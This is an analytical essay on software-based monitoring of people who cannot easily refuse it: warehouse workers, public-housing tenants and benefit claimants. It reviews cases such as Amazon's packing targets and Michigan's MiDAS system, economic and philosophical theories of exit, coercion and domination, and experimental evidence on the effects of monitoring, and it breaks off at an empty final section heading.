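# AI monitoring of people who cannot refuse it: evidence from work, rented housing and public benefits

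## Monitoring that people cannot refuse at work, in rented homes and on benefits

Monitoring is the systematic collection of data about a person by an employer, landlord, benefit agency or other body with power over them. Software now does much of this monitoring. Warehouse companies time tasks with handheld scanners, housing authorities search recorded video for unregistered guests, and benefit agencies run the records of unemployment and food aid claimants through fraud-detection programs. Some of these programs learn patterns from past cases, which is what most people now mean by artificial intelligence, and others apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Many of the people monitored need the wage, the flat or the payment and have no comparable alternative.

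JC, a former Amazon worker, packed boxes at a warehouse outside St. Louis, Missouri. She received a card that listed the steps of her job and the seconds allowed for each. Once an order appeared on her screen, she had 37 seconds to tape a box together, fetch the goods, scan every item, add bubble wrap, close and label the box and put it on the line, whether the order held one item or thirty. Her target was 80 boxes an hour, or 720 over nine hours. She described this to majority staff of the US Senate's health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) committee, who published her account in a December 2024 report. Amazon has long said it sets no fixed quotas, and in a 2020 letter to members of Congress it wrote of "target performance expectations" instead. It replied to the report by accusing the committee of twisting information to fit a false narrative. JC's card is evidence about one warehouse,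 but committee staff saw something similar on a tour of another, where workstation timers restarted with every scan.

In Steubenville, Ohio, a camera in public housing recorded Melanie Otis, a 52-year-old tenant with vision loss, lending her key fob to an unauthorised guest. The housing authority threatened to evict her, but let her stay after she explained that the guest was a friend bringing her groceries. MacMillan (2023) reported the case in *Eyes on the poor* for the *Washington Post*. The authority's director told the newspaper that other factors had also contributed to its concerns about her.

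In 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, an automated system for finding unemployment insurance fraud. Over two years the system issued accusations against more than 40,000 people with no human involvement. The state demanded repayment plus penalties of 400 percent, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000. An audit later found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Gilman (2026), a law professor who directs a civil advocacy clinic, reports in *Code and Consequences* that as a result more than a thousand people declared bankruptcy, marriages broke up, and people lost houses and jobs because of damaged credit scores.

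A false positive is a person whom a system wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, which in Michigan was about 7 percent. Other agencies and firms use risk scores, which rank people by predicted fraud, default or poor performance, and let staff decide what to do about those ranked highest. Precision does not measure the fraud that a system misses, and Gilman does not deny that such fraud exists. She cites a federal estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of the programme's total payments. She attributes most of today's benefit fraud to organised criminals using stolen identities, but most of the people MiDAS flagged were not such criminals.

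### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* supplied the terms used to study such situations. Exit means leaving a job, home or programme for a tolerable alternative. Voice means changing how one is treated through complaint, appeal, bargaining or law instead of leaving. Hirschman thought that economists had neglected voice and political scientists had neglected exit. Union members with poor leaders can campaign against them or quit the union, and parents who dislike a public school can complain to it or take their children out.

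In the book's main cases, people could leave fairly easily. In a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled having treated exit as "generally costless" except where loyalty held people back, and voice as the more demanding choice because it takes time, effort and sometimes money. That fits a shopper who can go to another store. For Otis, exit was harder, because she would have lost her home, while using her voice meant explaining who had visited her and why.

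Hirschman expected people who cannot leave to rely more on voice, since they have no other option, but he also held that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, by the political scientist Gehlbach, makes the second idea precise. In this model, exit and voice both cause losses. An organisation's leaders can prevent exit by choosing a policy that suits members better, and voice gives members a share of the gain from preventing their exit. It follows that members who could never leave would have no gain to share, because there would be no exit to prevent. Monitored people may therefore be silent because they are content or because they expect nothing from complaining, and an observer who counts complaints cannot tell which.

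People who cannot refuse monitoring can still influence it when officials or managers choose to listen. Before housing officials in Charlottesville, Virginia, installed new cameras, they met residents, who disliked the idea of staff watching for lease violations. The officials pledged not to use the footage to enforce leases. The British telecoms company BT designed software to allocate repair jobs with advice from the engineers who would do them. Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, reports that BT made the savings it had hoped for and the engineers kept a say in their schedules.

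### Formal and practical refusal

A person has a formal right to refuse monitoring when a law or contract allows it. They can refuse in practice only if they would still have a tolerable life afterwards. That depends on their outside option, which is the best alternative they have if they leave or are turned away. Free adults in a market economy nearly always have the formal right to quit a job or move out of a flat, but their outside options vary widely.

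If a worker quits because her employer times her work, her savings limit how long she can look for another job. With two weeks' rent in the bank, she has about two weeks. In the United States, she usually can't get unemployment insurance either, because states generally pay it to people who lost a job through no fault of their own. To qualify, she would have to persuade the agency that being timed gave her good cause to quit. If a few warehouses do most of the local hiring and all of them time their staff, her next employer may time her too. A migrant whose visa depends on one employer may have to leave the country if she quits.

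In housing, too, shortages and tenants' records help make monitoring hard to refuse. Tania Acabou, a single mother of two in New Bedford, Massachusetts, fought her housing authority over whether her ex-husband was living with her in breach of its limit on overnight guests. The authority had filmed her door for months. She says she gave it proof he lived elsewhere, and the authority says she would not admit he lived with her. She agreed to leave so that no formal eviction would appear on her record, and her new flat is smaller and more expensive. The same authority evicted Deborah Seekins in 2021. A landlord accepted her application but withdrew the offer after calling the authority for a reference. When MacMillan spoke to Seekins, who was 68, she was sleeping in her sister's basement.

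A tenant can also try to refuse the equipment itself. In Washington, D.C., in 2018, a woman tried to stop housing officials from entering her flat to install a camera's power box in her bedroom, and an officer arrested her and her son. She alleges in a lawsuit that the officer told her she had no rights as a public housing resident. The housing authority would not discuss the suit but said that none of its cameras faces the inside of a home. A reporter found these cases by looking for problems, and no data exist on how often housing agencies use footage to punish or evict. The cases show that leaving can be expensive even for a tenant who ends up with a clean record.

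Benefit claimants have the narrowest choice. An employee can apply to another employer and a tenant to another landlord, but a state runs one unemployment insurance programme, which pays only people who supply the required information and submit to its checks. A claimant who objects can withdraw the claim and go without the money.

### From data to decision

Monitoring helps or harms people through a process that starts with collecting and scoring data and leads to a decision and, for some people, an appeal. The people affected control very little of this process.

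Lawyers and economists use the term "algorithmic management" for software that assigns, paces, rates, pays or disciplines workers. In Amazon's French warehouses, each worker carries a scanner that records storing, picking and packing in real time, according to *Employee monitoring*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board. In the United States, Amazon told the Senate HELP Committee that it counts "unknown idle time" once a worker has spent 30 minutes of a shift logged off without a valid reason, or when a worker is logged on but inactive. More than an hour of this becomes "time off task". A spreadsheet that one worker gave the committee compared each person's hourly output with goals that appeared to come from central company databases, and its internal references suggested that managers used it at more than 60 sites. Managers see the results during the shift and can come over to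 ask where someone has been. Some workers can follow their own rate on a screen, while others hear about it from a manager days or weeks later.

Landlords buy tenant screening, meaning checks and scores used to accept or reject applicants, from companies that the applicants may never deal with. *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, explains that a screening firm compiles credit, criminal, income and eviction records into a report, sometimes with a score or a recommendation, and the owner then decides. Industry groups told GAO that screening helps owners avoid tenants who will not pay and catch forged pay stubs. GAO also looked at about 26,700 complaints about screening that a federal consumer agency received between January 2019 and September 2022, and roughly 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information. The count includes only people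 who suspected a mistake and complained, so it is weak evidence of how often reports are wrong.

Benefit agencies usually buy their software too. The vendors combine government files with data from private brokers. According to Gilman, they often claim trade secrecy while the agencies themselves do not understand what they have bought. In Michigan, MiDAS combined the scoring and the decision in one step by issuing the accusation itself.

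When several firms are involved in a decision, it is hard to tell who made it. Adams-Prassl describes companies that search criminal records for employers and sometimes attach one person's record to another. Their reports get little or no human review before the employer reads them. An employer who rejects an applicant can blame the report, and the company that wrote it did not reject anyone. Both act as gatekeepers, meaning people, firms or systems whose decisions control access to a job, home or benefit.

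An appeal is the last step and the only one the monitored person can start. It involves an administrative burden, meaning the time, paperwork and stress needed to get or keep a benefit, and tenants in court face a similar burden. The other side holds the evidence. A legal aid lawyer in New Bedford told the *Washington Post* that tenants without a lawyer often believe a housing authority that claims to have footage, never see any, and make bad decisions as a result. GAO notes that property owners may be unable to explain an algorithm's unfavorable result to the applicant. Benefit claimants in the United States have a constitutional right to a hearing before an agency cuts off their payments, but Gilman argues that a hearing achieves little when nobody there can explain how the software reached its result, and that court awards come years after the harm.

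### What a signature shows

Employers and landlords can often point to a signed form, but a worker's signature shows only that she would lose more by refusing, chiefly her job, than through any stress, lost privacy or risk of discipline from monitoring. If she could start an equally good job tomorrow, she would lose almost nothing by refusing, so her signature means that the monitoring hardly bothers her. If refusing would cost her three months' wages, she might sign whether she welcomes the system, has never thought about it, or would give up two months' pay to be rid of it.

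European regulators agree that employees are "almost never" able to give or refuse consent freely, according to official guidance that Adams-Prassl quotes. Elena Gramano, a labour lawyer at Bocconi University in Milan, goes further in Wolters Kluwer's *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection* (2026). She objects to treating employer and worker as formal equals who trade information and consent, because this leaves out the worker's economic dependence.

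An employer may not need workers' consent to monitor them. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled on the scanner data in Amazon's warehouses, using a test that did not depend on whether workers had agreed. One indicator registers two storage scans less than 1.25 seconds apart, which can be a sign of a handling error, and another registers more than ten minutes without a scan, as the trade publication PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* explains. The court found that these measures served the company's legitimate interests without excessive harm to workers' privacy, health or safety, according to the summary in ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). It objected to Amazon's keeping the indicators for 31 days, and cut the regulator's fine from €32 million to €15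 million.

### The question to test

The cases above suggest that monitoring is worse for people who cannot leave, but there are reasons to expect the opposite in some cases. A tenant who cannot move away from a violent building has more to gain from a working camera than one who can. Officials in Richmond, Virginia, told MacMillan that new cameras had helped to solve 10 of the 14 killings in the city's public housing in the previous year, though few of the agencies the newspaper contacted could produce any figures. One New Bedford tenant wanted more cameras. A worker stuck with a hostile supervisor might also prefer a scanner's count to the supervisor's opinion.

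To find out whether being unable to refuse monitoring changes its effects, researchers need to compare people who are under the same monitoring but have better or worse alternatives, and measure pay, health, output or housing the same way in each group. Such comparisons are hard to find because people with poor alternatives also tend to do different jobs, live in different buildings and face stricter monitoring. A study comparing warehouse packers with software engineers, for example, could not separate these differences from the effect of having no choice. Evidence that poor people under monitoring are harmed is much easier to collect, but it leaves open whether the harm came from the monitoring, from poverty or from being unable to refuse.

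## What economic and political theory predicts

Economic theory predicts how the same monitoring affects people with better and worse alternatives. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) use a model to explain why wages do not fall until everyone who wants a job has one. Employers in the model cannot watch workers all the time, so they pay enough to make the job worth keeping. When every employer does this, wages are too high for everyone to find work, and the risk of long unemployment keeps workers diligent.

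### The no-shirking condition

In the model, a worker either works properly or shirks. Shirking lets her avoid effort, which is worth e to her, but her employer catches shirkers at a rate q and fires them. If q is 0.5 a year, a shirker is caught after two years on average, and if q is 2, after six months. Workers also lose jobs at a rate b for other reasons, such as a closure. An unemployed person lives on an out-of-work income and finds a new job at a rate a. People discount the future at a rate r.

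A worker's employment rent is how much better off she is in the job than after losing it. Shirking saves her e a year and adds q to her yearly risk of losing the rent. She works properly if q times the rent is at least e, so the rent must be at least e/q.

The rent depends on the wage. Her yearly advantage from having the job is the wage, minus e, minus the income she would have out of work. The advantage does not last for ever, because after a dismissal she would eventually find another job (a), she may lose this one anyway (b), and later years matter less to her (r). The rent is therefore the yearly advantage divided by a + b + r. If it has to be at least e/q, then:

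wage ≥ out-of-work income + e + (e/q)(a + b + r)

An employer has to pay more to deter shirking when it is hard to detect and when new jobs are easy to find. If fired workers could find equally good jobs at once, no wage would deter it.

Suppose that out-of-work income is 10, in thousands of dollars a year, and that e is 2, b is 0.2 and r is 0.05. In one labour market a fired worker needs about seven months to find a job, so a is 1.8. In another she needs more than three years, so a is 0.3. In the model these figures correspond to unemployment of 10 and 40 percent. The lowest wages at which workers do not shirk are:

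| Time to find a new job | Loose monitoring (q = 0.5) | Tight monitoring (q = 2) | Fall in the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| About seven months (a = 1.8) | 20.2 | 14.05 | 6.15 |
| Over three years (a = 0.3) | 14.2 | 12.55 | 1.65 |

In both markets tight monitoring cuts the employment rent from 4 to 1.

### The puzzle

Employers save least by monitoring the workers whom dismissal would hurt most, because fear of long unemployment already keeps those workers diligent. Shapiro and Stiglitz add that search costs, moving expenses and the loss of skills specific to one employer can discipline workers as unemployment does. The threat of losing a visa would have the same effect. Yet Skott and Guy (2007), in *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, cite studies of retailing, banking and telecommunications in which large numbers of lower-paid workers came under closer monitoring.

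The savings in the table arise only if all employers tighten monitoring together. They then all pay less, so a fired worker's next job is worse and workers fear dismissal more. An employer who tightens monitoring alone does not change what other employers pay. It saves 0.75 in either market, so it has the same reason to watch trapped workers as mobile ones. Zhou (2019), in *Monitoring Intensity and Technology Choice in A Model of Unemployment*, lets each firm choose its own monitoring but applies the market-wide formula, which is why the gain from monitoring shrinks as unemployment rises in his model.

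The evidence on pay is mixed too. Zhou cites research on nurses and on petrochemical contractors in which closer supervision went with lower wages, as the no-shirking condition implies, and another study that found no such link. In his own model, pay and monitoring can move in the same direction or in opposite directions, depending on what has changed. For example, firms raise both when they have more capital.

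Shapiro and Stiglitz also found that competing firms can monitor too much. In a simple case where output rises in proportion to employment, people would be better off overall with fewer jobs and less supervision, because higher unemployment would deter some shirking without using resources. They suggested taxing monitoring and returning the proceeds to firms.

### Why employers might watch trapped workers anyway

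One possible explanation is that monitoring has become cheap. In the table's example, if monitoring costs 3 per worker, employers gain by jointly monitoring mobile workers but lose by monitoring trapped ones. If the cost falls to 1, they gain from monitoring both groups. Cheap software can therefore explain why monitoring has spread to trapped workers, but not why they would face more of it than other people.

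Askenazy (2020), in *Worker Surveillance Capital, Labour Share and Productivity*, models how cheap monitoring might affect a whole economy. The firm in his model divides a fixed stock of capital between production equipment and surveillance tools, and it can get effort from workers through better pay or through surveillance. While the tools are poor, the firm buys none, and wages, profits and productivity grow together. Once the tools are good enough, the firm shifts capital from production to surveillance. In a simulation, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 54 percent in ten years, productivity growth halves to about 1.3 percent a year, and profits grow faster. The fall in labour's share resembles American data, but Askenazy lists other possible causes, including globalisation and market concentration, and a simulation cannot show which is responsible.

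In this model, workers eventually stop the decline by refusing jobs in which the reward is too small for the strain. In one version, this limit takes effect after 22 years. Firms then put less capital into surveillance, and productivity growth recovers. Workers who have to accept a worse balance between reward and strain would reach the limit later, and the decline would last longer.

Another explanation is that monitoring makes people work harder, which the model of Shapiro and Stiglitz rules out by fixing the level of effort. Suppose a legal minimum or a company pay scale holds the wage at 16, and employers set the pace. The no-shirking condition then gives the highest effort they can demand. Tight monitoring raises it from 2.9 to 4.7 in the slow labour market and from 1.2 to 3.0 in the quick one. The gain is about 1.8 in both, but the trapped workers in the slow market end up working much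 harder. If out-of-work income also falls from 10 to 7, the gain rises by half. This largely resolves the puzzle, because employers facing a fixed wage benefit from monitoring through extra effort, and they gain more from people with less to fall back on.

In Skott and Guy's more detailed model of effort, workers choose how hard to work, and better monitoring makes their job security depend more on that choice. One example is a truck driver whose employer once had only a vague idea where he was and can now track his truck by satellite, which reduces his power without changing his skills. When monitoring of such workers improves, their effort always rises in the model, while their pay depends on how easily they and more powerful workers can replace each other. In one simulation with moderate substitution, effort rises by 60 percent and pay by 29 percent. With fairly low substitution, pay barely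 changes. With very little substitution, effort rises by 36 percent, pay falls by 43 percent and unemployment rises from 21 to 25 percent. Skott and Guy think low substitution is more realistic, because estimates of substitution between workers with different skills are low.

Their model doesn't explain why monitoring falls on low-paid workers, because they assume that technology has made those workers easier to watch. Skott (2023), in *Earnings Inequality, Power Bias, and Mismatch*, adds that declining unions and falling minimum wages have reinforced the effect.

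In *The Labor Market and Corporate Structure* (1997), Acemoglu and Newman find that higher wages go with less monitoring, whether regulation, unions or strong demand for labour raised the wages. A well-paid worker has more to lose by being fired, so her employer can supervise her less. This implies that employers monitor more where weak demand for labour keeps pay low. In the published version, *Labor Market and Corporate Structure* (2002), they argue that rules that raise wages, and so reduce monitoring, may increase output net of costs even though they reduce employment.

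Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, argue that employers can also use recordings of calls, screens and documents to train AI systems that reproduce workers' expertise. In their model, the firm can fall back on the AI if a worker leaves, so her later wage falls. Workers who understand this hold back what they know, and sometimes everyone ends up worse off, including the firm. This incentive to record is strongest for people whose skills are worth copying, so it may lead firms to monitor their best performers, who often have good alternatives.

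### Compensating pay and monopsony

A rival view holds that employers have to pay extra for unpleasant monitoring. If workers dislike a camera enough to want higher pay for it, and other firms offer the same job without one, the employer must raise their pay or lose them. It will install the camera only if the camera brings in more than the extra pay, and workers end up no worse off. Milton Friedman made the general point when he wrote that the existence of other employers protects a worker from coercion by her own. Experiments have since measured how much extra pay people ask for, but the argument depends on employers competing for workers.

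An employer has monopsony power when it can cut pay without losing all its workers. Naidu and Dube (2024), in *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, trace this power to markets with few employers, the difficulty of searching for jobs, and differences between jobs that make some hard to replace. They studied pairs of workers in Oregon who left the same firm for new employers that paid differently. Where pay was 10 percent higher, workers were typically 20 to 30 percent less likely to quit. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that paid 10 percent less would eventually lose all its workers. Low-wage workers responded less to pay than others. After the pandemic, when employers struggled to hire, workers without degrees became much more willing to leave low-paying firms.

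Monopsony does not necessarily lead to too much monitoring. Dube, Naidu and Reich (2022), in *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, show that if all workers have the same tastes, a powerful employer gives them a worse deal overall but still divides it between pay and conditions the way they would choose. Such an employer would cut wages rather than install a camera that harms workers more than it benefits the employer.

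The result changes when workers differ, because the employer then sets conditions to suit the worker closest to leaving. In the model, this worker cares least about conditions relative to pay, so the firm provides worse conditions than its average worker would choose. By the same logic, an employer can ignore the objections of people who strongly dislike monitoring but will stay regardless.

Dube and colleagues surveyed Walmart workers about hypothetical job offers and found that they would give up 6 to 8 percent of their wages for a moderate improvement (one standard deviation) in dignity at work, which included respect, fairness, help from colleagues and the chance to express oneself. Workers valued good conditions more when pay was higher. The competitive model implies that employers must offset higher pay with worse conditions, but the researchers found no fall in dignity when Walmart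 raised its company minimum wage to $11 an hour. However, their dignity questions did not cover the pace of work, which monitoring might affect.

Having few other job options also changes how a performance record affects a worker. In *Motivation Under Monopsony* (2026), Stratton models careers in which outside offers are rare. Unexpectedly good work then brings only a small raise, because no other employer is bidding for the worker, while unexpectedly poor work brings a large pay cut or the end of the job. Workers respond by aiming for acceptable results and avoiding risks. A monitoring system that records every result would expose them to more losses than gains.

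### Coercion

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models slavery, serfdom and forced labour. In the model, workers with worse alternatives face harsher treatment, the opposite of the result in the no-shirking table. The employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusing worse for the worker, including guards, confiscated identity documents and courts that favour employers. A worker who refuses the job gets her outside option minus the harm the guns do.

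In the model, an employer pays a worker only when her work succeeds, and it succeeds more often if she works harder. Coercion reduces what the employer must pay for each success, so it is worth most when successes are frequent. A worker with poor alternatives will accept harsher terms, so the employer demands more effort from her, which makes coercion more profitable. Coercion in the model raises output per worker but always lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer.

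The model assumes that employers do not compete for workers and cannot observe effort directly, which limits how far its results apply to ordinary jobs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if an employer could dictate effort, the amount of coercion would no longer depend on the worker's alternatives. Employers with perfect monitoring would therefore have no reason in this model to treat trapped workers more harshly than others.

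A firm that times its packers does not hold them by force, but bad references and eviction records make monitoring harder to refuse. Powerful employers can also act through the state. Dippel, Greif and Trefler, in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, describe how plantation owners in the British West Indies after slavery lobbied for policies such as evicting and jailing small farmers who squatted on land, because those farms gave workers somewhere else to earn a living.

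### Domination and private government

Economic models measure harm by pay, effort and lost jobs. Some political philosophers object to the employer's or landlord's power even when nobody uses it. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines domination as one person's capacity to interfere in another's choices at will, without having to consider her interests or opinions. A kind master's slave is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. By this standard, Melanie Otis in Steubenville was dominated if her housing authority was free to decide either way about her unauthorised guest, even though it let her stay.

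Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea of freedom as the absence of interference, reply that a power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. On their view, if there is a one in a thousand chance that a landlord will use its footage against a tenant, the landlord has reduced her freedom very little. Pettit answers that a tenant might lower those odds by flattering the staff, but flattery would not make her free.

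The disagreement affects what counts as evidence. If Carter and Kramer are right, researchers should count punishments and estimate how likely they are. If Pettit is right, researchers also need to know who can see the data, what rules bind those people and whether the monitored person can contest a decision. On his account, monitoring might reduce domination if a scanner applies a published rule to everyone, because a supervisor then has less room for favouritism. A secret score gives the supervisor more room for it.

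Elizabeth Anderson applied similar ideas to work in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience, and that it is private when the people under it have no say in how it runs. By this definition, she argues, most American workplaces are private governments. One of her examples is Apple, which made shop workers wait unpaid for up to half an hour a day to have their bags searched. She thinks the freedom to quit is too weak a safeguard, since a dictatorship is still a dictatorship if its citizens can emigrate. Her main remedy is to give workers a say in how the firm is run.

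The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same book that employers who want to attract good staff have reason to treat them well, and that some restrictions protect colleagues. His argument depends on employers competing for workers, and Naidu and Dube found that competition to be weak, particularly for low-wage workers. In *Exit Left* (2017), Robert Taylor accepts that domination is the problem but prefers to make leaving easier, for example by giving money to people who want to change jobs. He and Anderson disagree about whether exit or voice would help monitored people more. Neither remedy would do much for a benefit claimant who has to deal with a single agency and secret software.

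### Landlords and benefit agencies

The wage models partly apply to housing. Eviction works like dismissal, and a tenant whose flat is much better or cheaper than her alternatives has the equivalent of an employment rent. Subsidised public housing makes this advantage large, so the no-shirking logic again implies that landlords need to do little monitoring. But landlords also worry about choosing the wrong tenant, and Shapiro and Stiglitz leave out selection by assuming that all workers are identical. Tenant screening needs a different theory, in which gatekeepers use records to guess who will pay.

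Miceli and Sirmans (2013), in *Efficiency rents*, reverse the roles and ask what disciplines the landlord. If a landlord neglects repairs, some tenants leave, and the landlord is penalised by losing rent while the flat stands empty. In a city with almost no empty flats, a new tenant moves in at once and this penalty disappears. They argue that laws requiring habitable homes add another penalty, which reduces the need for the market one. The same reasoning applies to landlords who install cameras that tenants dislike, except that few laws penalise them when the market does not. *The State of Evictions (2026)*, a law essay, argues that the threat of eviction helps landlords raise rents and skip maintenance, and that this threat comes from the public power behind their property rights.

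The models fit benefit agencies worst. An agency pays no wage, so it cannot offer extra money in exchange for monitoring or cut pay when monitoring improves. An employer loses output when a worker leaves, and a landlord may lose rent, but an agency saves money when a claimant gives up, so exit does not push it to treat claimants better. Claimants are left with voice, which they can use through appeals, courts and elections.

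The no-shirking condition can still describe deterrence, with the payment and penalties as what a cheat stands to lose. It assumes, however, that the system catches only cheats. Suppose that an employer also wrongly fires honest workers at a rate f. The condition becomes:

wage ≥ out-of-work income + e + e(a + b + f + r)/(q − f)

Errors weaken the reward for honesty, because honest people may lose the job too. In the earlier example, with quick re-employment and tight monitoring, the necessary wage rises from 14.05 to 18.1 if f is 1. In the slow market it rises from 12.55 to 15.1, which is more than the 14.2 that loose but accurate monitoring required. An agency cannot raise payments to offset its mistakes. If most of the people its system accuses are innocent, as with Michigan's MiDAS, the system harms claimants and gives them less reason to be honest.

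### Predictions that evidence could test

1. When monitoring spreads through a labour market, pay should fall most where new jobs are easy to find, according to the no-shirking model. If employers have to compensate workers for monitoring, pay should rise there instead. Where a minimum wage fixes pay, the effect should appear in the pace of work.

2. When people's alternatives get worse, for example because a large employer closes or the state cuts unemployment benefits, remaining employers should tighten monitoring if the reasoning about low pay or coercion is right. The market-wide no-shirking model implies that they should relax it.

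3. At the same fixed wage, the same monitoring system should extract more effort from workers with less to fall back on, and probably cause them more strain.

4. Landlords should add unpopular monitoring more readily, and lose fewer tenants by doing so, where few flats stand empty.

5. If domination matters in its own right, a real power to inspect and contest the data should make people less guarded and deferential, even if the number of punishments stays the same. If only the likelihood of punishment matters, their behaviour should not change.

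## Randomised experiments on monitoring

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose which people to monitor. This makes the monitored and unmonitored groups alike on average, so a later difference in output, stress or quitting comes from the monitoring or chance, not from differences between their jobs.

### What the pooled studies show

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, averaged the results of 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found that electronic monitoring raises stress, and found no evidence that it improves performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reached much the same result from 70 samples. An earlier draft by Ravid's team, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance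 of Workers* (2020), drew on 73 samples and was more favourable to monitoring.

The table gives effects as correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are zero when two things are unrelated. The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
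| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance (task performance in the draft) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half its staff and the correlation between monitoring and stress were 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 times in 100. If the correlation were 0.19, it would be about 61 times. Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects matter because people work under monitoring for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but many of the studies lasted minutes, so they cannot show whether the strain builds up or people get used to it.

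The disagreement over performance comes partly from mixing different kinds of monitoring. In Ravid and colleagues' 2020 draft, task performance rose most where employers monitored for administrative or safety reasons (0.20), and did not rise where they gave no reason (−0.05). Siegel and colleagues left out one kind of safety monitoring, hospital systems that track handwashing, because washing hands is a single simple behaviour. Results also vary widely between studies. Ravid and colleagues estimated in the draft that true effects on task performance mostly lie between −0.12 and 0.26, so monitoring probably improves performance in some settings and lowers it in others. Once they had 94 samples, they no longer found a general gain.

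The evidence on stress is more consistent, but most of it does not come from experiments. Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and stress in 13 laboratory samples and a correlation of 0.16 in 21 field samples. They conclude that laboratory studies probably understate the effect, since nobody's job depends on the result. In one study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Only three of the field studies in the whole meta-analysis were experiments. The others compared monitored with unmonitored workers, or asked people how much monitoring they faced. Much of this research took place in call centres, where work can be stressful for other reasons.

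Some of the conditions JC described at the Amazon warehouse also appear in the data. Monitoring was more strongly linked to lower job satisfaction when workers had performance targets (−0.25) than when they had none (−0.08), and to higher stress when the system gave feedback (0.27) than when it did not (−0.02). These differences are suggestive at best, because only two satisfaction samples involved targets and only four stress samples involved feedback. Siegel and colleagues also found slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time online, among monitored workers (0.09). Neither team sorted its studies by how easily participants could have found another job.

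### Better work and more quitting

Cai, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Money or Monitoring*, measured what workers do when they can leave. They studied a Chinese electric car maker where about a quarter of new workers left within ten days. Plant staff already visited each work station about 11 times a week, for around five minutes, to watch people work. The researchers randomly chose about 40 percent of the 79 stations that had at least one recent hire. For six weeks, a monitor was to make one extra visit a week to each chosen station and rate every worker there on production, safety, quality and attitude. The extra visit took about eight minutes.

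Team managers score each worker out of 100 every month. The extra visits raised the average score by 3.1 points, from about 81. Workers at the chosen stations also earned slightly more in performance bonuses, by only a few US dollars a month, and their hours did not change. The scores are weaker evidence because the team managers who gave them also logged the visits each week and could see which stations were getting more. But the bonuses, which also rose, depended on records kept by other staff.

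By the end of the year, workers at the chosen stations were 12.5 percentage points less likely to still be at the firm. The gap opened about a week after the visits began. The people who left were no worse at their jobs than those who stayed, so the visits did not help the firm shed its weakest workers.

Cai, Luo and Wang estimate that hiring, training and equipping a new worker costs 2,193 yuan. Across the 114 workers they counted at the chosen stations, the additional departures cost the firm 31,236 yuan, while better work brought in 13,261 yuan. The monitors' time cost another 1,980 yuan. They infer the value of better work from bonuses, assuming that workers and the firm split it equally, so the estimate of the gains is rough.

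On the same figures, the visits would have been profitable if the departure rate had risen by less than about 4.5 percentage points. If nobody had been able to leave, the firm would have gained roughly 11,300 yuan, assuming that workers who could not leave improved as much as the others. Quitting made the extra monitoring unprofitable, so an employer whose workers cannot quit would not have this reason to stop.

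The researchers also gave some new workers a bonus of 1,600 yuan, nearly half a month's pay. Some heard about it with the job offer, and others received it as a surprise a month into the job. The bonus raised workers' hours and kept more of them at the firm, partly because they had to repay it if they left before the end of December. It did not improve their scores. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, monitoring deters shirking more strongly when a worker has more to lose, but Cai, Luo and Wang found no sign that a bonus changed the effect of the visits on work, though few workers received both.

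Other field experiments have found clearer gains. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known one, published by Nagin and colleagues in 2002, in which a call-centre company varied how often it checked employees' calls. Suspected bad calls fell when employees knew that the company was checking more, although some employees behaved the same either way. In Liberia, truck drivers who were randomly assigned to monitoring worked harder on average, although a few did less. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline captains saved fuel, particularly when they had a limit to meet.

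Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, studied commuter minibuses in Kenya. Drivers typically pay the vehicle's owner a set sum each day and keep the remaining fares, so they can earn more by driving in ways that wear out the bus. The researchers put tracking devices in the buses and randomly chose which owners could see the data on a phone app. Those owners changed the terms they offered, and their drivers worked harder and took fewer risks with the vehicle, which lowered the owners' costs and raised their profits. The gain came from a better bargain between owner and driver as well as from the monitoring itself, whereas JC, the Amazon packer, had no comparable bargain to renegotiate.

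### The price of accepting monitoring

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested the theory of compensating pay among online workers in *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy*. People asked for higher pay to take a job with monitoring than to take one without it.

This supports the idea that workers see monitoring as a drawback, but it does not show that employers pay extra to make up for it. The pay a person asks for also has the same weakness as a signature on a consent form, because it depends on their alternatives. Someone with one job offer and rent due may accept the monitored job at the standard rate even if they dislike monitoring as much as someone who can hold out for more.

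### Distrust and explanations

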